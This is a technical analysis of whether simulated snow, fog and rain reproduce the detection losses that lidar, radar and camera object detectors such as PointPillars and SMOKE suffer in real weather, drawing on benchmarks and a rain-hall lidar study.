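With lidar, PointPillars scored 21 points higher in real light snow than on the clean scenes, and 25 points higher in moderate snow. Falling snow doesn't help lidar detect cars, so the snowy scenes were probably easier, perhaps because the cars were closer or less hidden. Focals Conv shows the same pattern when it combines lidar with images.

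Simulated snow from 3D_Corruptions_AD lowered the lidar score by 8 and 10 points, as expected. Dividing these losses by the apparent gains in real snow gives ratios of about −0.4, which can't be used to judge the simulator.

If the snowy scenes were also easier for the camera, SMOKE's real drop was larger than the table implies and its drop ratios should be lower. If its clean score on those roads were 42.2, only 3.4 points higher than assumed, its ratio in light snow would fall from 1.25 to 1. The evidence that synthetic light snow over-predicts failures is therefore very weak.

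The radar results suggest the opposite for fog. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than a car radar's wavelength of about four millimetres, so they barely weaken its signal. Yet PointPillars lost 69% of its clean score with one radar and 87% with the other. Something other than fog, such as more distant traffic, must have caused most of that loss.

SMOKE lost 80% of its score in the same fog recordings. If it would have scored only 24 on those roads in clear air, the drop caused by real fog would be 16 points, and MultiCorrupt's ratio would rise from 0.52 to 1. So the low ratios for fog don't establish that synthetic fog is too mild either.

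Conditions other than weather can greatly affect scores. On the recordings from bumpy roads, a group not defined by snow or fog, SMOKE scored only 15.77, 23 points below its clean score. Part of that loss may come from the labels. Annotators drew the boxes in the lidar data, so a box can be in the wrong place in the image when a bump shifts the camera relative to the lidar.

Darkness is another possible cause. About 41% of the real-world frames come from night drives, and night makes detection harder for a camera but not for a lidar. If the snow recordings include a larger share of night driving, that would widen the gap between the two sensors.

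The test sets are also small. A sequence contains 67 labelled frames on average, and 22.4% of the real set is for testing. If that share applies to each condition, the moderate-snow test has about 270 frames from four sequences, so one unusual street could noticeably change the result.

### Unmeasured severity

*S2R-Bench* matches synthetic weather to real weather by name, without measured visibility, so its low fog ratios may reflect the simulators' settings more than how they model the optics of fog. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* gives the lack of visibility labels in real datasets as a reason for testing on synthetic fog. Synthetic fog makes severity controllable, but testing on it doesn't show how much detection worsens in real fog.

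Images of real rain have the same problem. Halder and colleagues could only sort nuScenes images into clear and rainy, because weather stations report hourly averages, which are too coarse to show how hard it was raining when each image was taken.

If the real rainfall rate wasn't measured, the tester's choice of synthetic rainfall largely determines how closely the failure rates match. Tremblay and colleagues put the loss in object detection from their computed rain at about 15%. YOLOv2 lost 50% in real rain, so the ratio of synthetic to real loss is 0.3. With the 200 mm/h rain described earlier, the ratio is 0.8.

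### The same fog after different training

Training can change the drop ratio even if the simulator and the recordings stay the same. *S2R-Bench* also reports results for the SMOKE detector after training on the real bad-weather set. Its score rose from 7.90 to 21.54 in real fog and from 9.09 to 21.99 in moderate snow. The first version of the detector had therefore failed to use much of the information still in the images.

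The retrained SMOKE scored 25.14 on clean images, judging by the same recurring values. Its score fell by 3.6 points in real fog, compared with between 5 and 6 points in synthetic fog.

| Simulated fog | Drop ratio, trained on clean data | Drop ratio, trained on real bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| 3D_Corruptions_AD | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| MultiCorrupt | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| RoboDepth | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The same fog under-predicts the loss for one version of SMOKE and over-predicts it for the other. The ratios for the second version are imprecise because the real drop is small. If that drop were two points larger or smaller, a ratio of 1.7 would become 1.1 or 3.9. In moderate snow, the ratios rise even more, from 0.55–0.79 for the first version to 2.7–3.5 for the second.

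The match in fog may be close after this training because the retrained detector had learned to cope with real fog but had never seen simulated fog. This is more likely than the explanation in *S2R-Bench*, that fog affects sensors fairly uniformly, because the fog was just as uniform for the detector trained on clean data, whose match was worse in fog than in any other weather condition. A drop ratio measured on one detector may therefore be wrong for another with different training, even if both have the same architecture.

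One exact match between real and simulated fog is probably a mistake. For PointPillars trained on simulated data, *S2R-Bench* reports the same lidar scores in real fog as in Robo3D's simulated fog, 24.42 for three-dimensional boxes and 25.17 for boxes seen from above. It lists the same two scores for PointPillars trained on clean data and tested in simulated fog. Two differently trained detectors are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on both measures, so someone probably copied the values into the wrong table.

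### Lidar at a matched rainfall intensity

A rain hall allows a much better-controlled comparison. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) argued that a rigorous test of simulated rain needs scans of the same objects in the same positions in both natural rain and clear weather, and noted that no public dataset offered this at the time. A hall can keep the objects in place, but its rain is artificial.

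Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, compared a real lidar with a detailed simulation of it. They placed a dark plate that reflected 3% of light 5 to 20 metres from the lidar in a large Japanese rain hall. They then simulated the sensor, plate and rain, using the drop sizes measured in the hall. Their detection rate is the number of lidar points on the plate in rain divided by the number in dry air. The table gives the percentage of points lost and ratios calculated from those percentages.

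| Rainfall | 15 m, real | 15 m, simulated | Ratio | 20 m, real | 20 m, simulated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mm/h | 10.7 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 11.9 | 6.1 | 0.51 |
| 32 mm/h | 12.5 | 6.8 | 0.54 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 0.79 |
| 66 mm/h | 13.8 | 8.4 | 0.61 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 0.69 |
| 98 mm/h | 14.8 | 11.8 | 0.80 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 0.80 |

The simulation underpredicts the loss in all eight cases, by 20% to 69%. At 5 metres, neither the real nor the simulated lidar lost any points. At 10 metres, the real lidar lost 3.5% of its points in the heaviest rain and the simulated one lost none.

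Haider and colleagues report good agreement, with an average error of 2.1% in the detection rate. That figure equals the mean gap over all 20 combinations of rainfall and distance. In ten of these, including the four dry ones, both lidars kept every point. In the eight cases above, the average gap is 4.9 percentage points, about a third of the average real loss of 14 points. As with the 30% criterion, the error is small relative to the score but large relative to the loss.

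At 15 metres, the first 16 mm/h of real rain removed 10.7% of the points, and the next 82 mm/h removed only another 4.1%. In the simulation, the first 16 mm/h removed 3.3%, and the next 82 mm/h removed another 8.5%. The simulation therefore greatly underestimates the loss from the first 16 mm/h but overestimates the additional loss as the rain gets heavier.

Water on the plate or the sensor could explain this. Both get wet in any steady rain and don't get much wetter as it intensifies, while the simulated rain consists only of drops in the air. If that is the cause, simulating more drops would correct the total at one rainfall intensity but make it wrong at the others.

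Matching the drop sizes reduced the average error in the simulated weakening of the lidar signal from 31.6% with the Marshall-Palmer formula to 16.2% with the sizes measured in the hall. So about half of the error in a simulation matched only by rainfall intensity can come from the wrong mix of drop sizes.

These are the best-matched ratios for rain, but they are based on points on a plate, not on detections. A detector can find a pedestrian who has lost 15% of their points, so the loss of detections could be close to zero. For a distant person with only a few points, it could be much larger than 15%.

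### False detections

Haider and colleagues measured false points by counting the points between the sensor and the plate and dividing by the number of points on the dry plate. There were no false points in dry air, so no clean score has to be subtracted. In rain of 98 mm/h with the plate at 20 metres, the share was 22.7% for the real lidar and 20.2% in the simulation, a ratio of 0.89. At 15 and 20 metres, the ratios range from 0.75 to 1.04, closer to 1 than those for lost points. The simulation produced more false points than the real lidar in only one of the 16 combinations of rain and distance.

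Fog was harder to reproduce, although Haider and colleagues matched it by visibility. They tested a plate 15.3 metres away in the CARISSMA hall. The average error was 7.5% for the detection rate but 48.2% for false points, and it grew as the fog became denser. In the thickest fog, false points can outnumber those on the plate several times over. They did not measure droplet sizes, which they suggest is one reason for the mismatch, and they had trouble keeping the visibility constant. The published averages don't show whether the simulation produced too many false points or too few.

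Real lidars also differ greatly from one another in fog. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* counted echoes from empty air at different measured visibilities. A Blickfeld lidar, the make that Haider and colleagues simulated, began returning them when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, and an Ouster lidar below 800 metres. A Velodyne returned almost none at any recorded visibility. A fog simulation that gives the right number of false points for one of these sensors would be wrong for the other two at the same MOR.

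A detector may ignore a scattered cloud of false points rather than report a false object. For cameras, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports false detections directly. It compares drone detection in identical rendered scenes with and without weather. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over several versions of the YOLO detector.

| Rendered weather | mAP | Missed drones |
|---|---|---|
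| Snow | −8.1 | +15.8 |
| Fog | −6.2 | +12.7 |

The share of false detections hardly changed. The weather made drones too faint to detect without creating anything that looked like one.

A simulator that only obscures the scene would not reproduce the false detections that drops on a windscreen can cause, even if it produced the right miss rate. The miss rate rose about twice as much as mAP fell. The same detectors have not been tested in real weather, so these figures cannot be checked against real failure rates.

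### Agreement on individual objects

None of these comparisons shows whether real and synthetic weather hide the same objects. *S2R-Bench* has different cars in its real and synthetic scenes, so nobody can check whether the same ones are missed. Haider and colleagues used the same plate in both tests but reported only the number of points on it. Their results by distance come closest to showing whether the same objects are hidden, and in those results the simulated losses start farther from the sensor than the real ones.

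SMOKE nearly fails in snow and fog, so even a matched comparison would be uninformative. Suppose a detector misses 92 of 100 cars in real fog, and a simulator makes it miss 50 of the same 100 cars at random. About 46 of those 50 would also be real misses, so 92% of the predicted failures would appear correct even though they were unrelated to which cars the fog hides. A useful test needs weather in which the detector still finds a good share of the objects, so that agreement by chance is low.
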